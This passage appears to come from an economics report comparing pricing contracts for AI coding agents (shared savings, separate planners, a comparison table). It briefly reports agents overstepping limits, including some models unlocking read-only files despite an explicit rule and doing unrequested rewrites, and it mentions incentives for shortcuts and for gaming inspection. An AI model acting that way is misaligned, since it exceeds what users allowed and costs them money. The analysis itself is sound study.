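The contract also has to specify what happens at the ceiling. If the provider must finish at its own expense, it may declare the job done too early. If the agent must stop and ask, the user keeps control but may feel obliged to pay for the rest of a half-finished repair.

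### Shared savings

Under shared savings, the two sides agree on a target bill and divide the difference if the actual bill is lower. If they also divide overruns this way, the contract works like a two-part tariff. A provider that keeps half of any savings loses only half the price of each token it avoids using, so a $4 token price is effectively $2, which equals the cost in the worked example.

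Suppose the target is the $49.33 that a provider with an α of 0.8 would have charged under metering. The provider now uses 9 million tokens instead of 12.3 million, which would cost $36 at the metered price. It keeps half of the $13.33 saving, so the user pays $42.67. The provider's profit is still $24.67, and the user is 91 cents better off. A lower target would leave the user with more but give the provider less reason to agree.

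The higher the provider's margin, the larger the share of the savings it needs to break even when it reduces usage. If tokens that sell for a dollar cost the provider 15 cents, it loses 85 cents of profit for each dollar cut from the bill, so it needs 85% of the savings. Medicare's joint-replacement trial let hospitals keep all of their savings, up to a limit. As with a fixed price per task, the target against which savings are measured should not depend on the provider's own past bills.

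### Letting someone else set the scope

A buyer can also have one party decide what work is needed and pay another to do it. In Ellis and McGuire's model, the doctor decides on treatment and the hospital earns the profit, but the doctor still gives some weight to the hospital's interests. They expected competition to make this problem worse, because a hospital that receives a fixed payment would look for doctors who order little, while one that profits from every service would look for doctors who order a lot. The separation therefore protects the patient only if the hospital can't choose or reward the doctor who decides.

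For an AI agent, a model from another company could read the invoicing code and write a plan specifying which files the agent may change, whether it should write tests and when it must ask. At the invented prices, reading 30,000 tokens and writing a 1,000-token plan would cost about 11 cents. If the plan's only benefit were preventing the unwanted 98-cent rewrite, it would pay for itself as long as the agent would otherwise have done that rewrite in more than about one task in nine.

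Such a plan could help with overreach as well as cost, since an explicit rule stopped most of the models in Lim and Neo's audits from unlocking read-only files. The rule didn't stop all of them, so the framework should also block forbidden actions. A token limit would be harder for the planner to set, because models predict token use badly.

The planner's provider also needs the right incentives. If it charges by the token, it earns more from longer plans, and if it also sells the agent, the original conflict of interest largely remains. An employer could have its own staff plan expensive jobs, but for most small repairs their time would cost more than the repair itself. Using a separate planner still needs a direct test with AI agents.

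### The designs compared

In the table, T stands for theory, M for medical evidence and A for AI evidence, which includes simulations with AI models. The columns on who pays and what to measure follow from the contracts' terms, so they count as theory.

| Pricing design | Who pays for extra work | Likely error | Effect on overreach | Effect on sprawl | What the parties must measure | What the developer gains by training for |
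|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, by token or character | User | Too much when capacity is idle (T, M, A) | Rewards long unrequested work (T) | Rewards it if the provider cares little about users (T) | Tokens or characters used | Better results, with little reason to save tokens (T) |
| Flat fee | Provider | Too little (T, M) | Discourages long unrequested work but not short commands (T) | Discourages it (T) | Quality and usage limits | Brevity, sometimes too much (T) |
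| Fixed price per task | Provider | Too little, or one job split into several (T) | Discourages long unrequested work but not short commands (T) | Discourages it (T, M) | Whether the task is finished | Fewer tokens per task (T) |
| Payment by result | Provider | Too little on hard cases (T) | Rewards shortcuts (T) | Discourages it (T) | Whether the result is real | Whatever counts as a result (T) |
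| Fixed fee plus part of the cost | Both | Smaller errors in either direction (T, M) | Weakly discourages long unrequested work (T) | Weakly discourages it (T) | The provider's costs and α | Moderate economy (T) |
| Share of the result's value | Provider | Too little, or a weaker model (T, A) | Rewards shortcuts (T) | Discourages it (T) | Value and chance of success | Success at low cost (T) |
| Payment by result with inspection | Provider | Too little if inspection is expensive (T, A) | Discourages it if inspectors read the logs (T) | Discourages it (T) | Quality, sometimes in detail | Work that passes inspection (T) |
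| Payment on leaving, based on the record | Provider | Too little if the assumed success rates are wrong (T) | Rewards shortcuts (T) | Discourages it (T) | Successes, failures and expected rates | Reliable success (T) |
| Reverse auction | Provider | About right if quality scores are accurate (T, A) | None unless the score includes it (T) | Discourages it (T, A) | Quality on typical tasks | Quality that is worth its cost (T) |
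| Fee plus tokens at cost | User, at cost | About right, but too much if the provider ignores the bill (T) | Removes the profit from long unrequested work (T) | Removes the profit from it (T) | The cost of another token | Better results, with no profit from extra tokens (T) |
| Metered price with a ceiling | User up to the ceiling, then provider | Too much on easy tasks, too little on hard ones (T) | Rewards long unrequested work below the ceiling (T) | Limits it (T) | Tokens used and whether the task is finished | Finishing within the ceiling (T) |
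| Shared savings | Both | Depends on the provider's share and the target (T) | Weakens the reward for long unrequested work (T) | Discourages it if the provider's share is large enough (T, M) | A fair target and the actual bill | Fewer tokens, if its share exceeds its margin (T) |
| Separate party sets the scope | User | Depends on the scope-setter's judgment (T) | Limits it where rules are explicit (A) | Limits optional work (T) | Whether the agent stayed within the scope | Following the agreed scope (T) |
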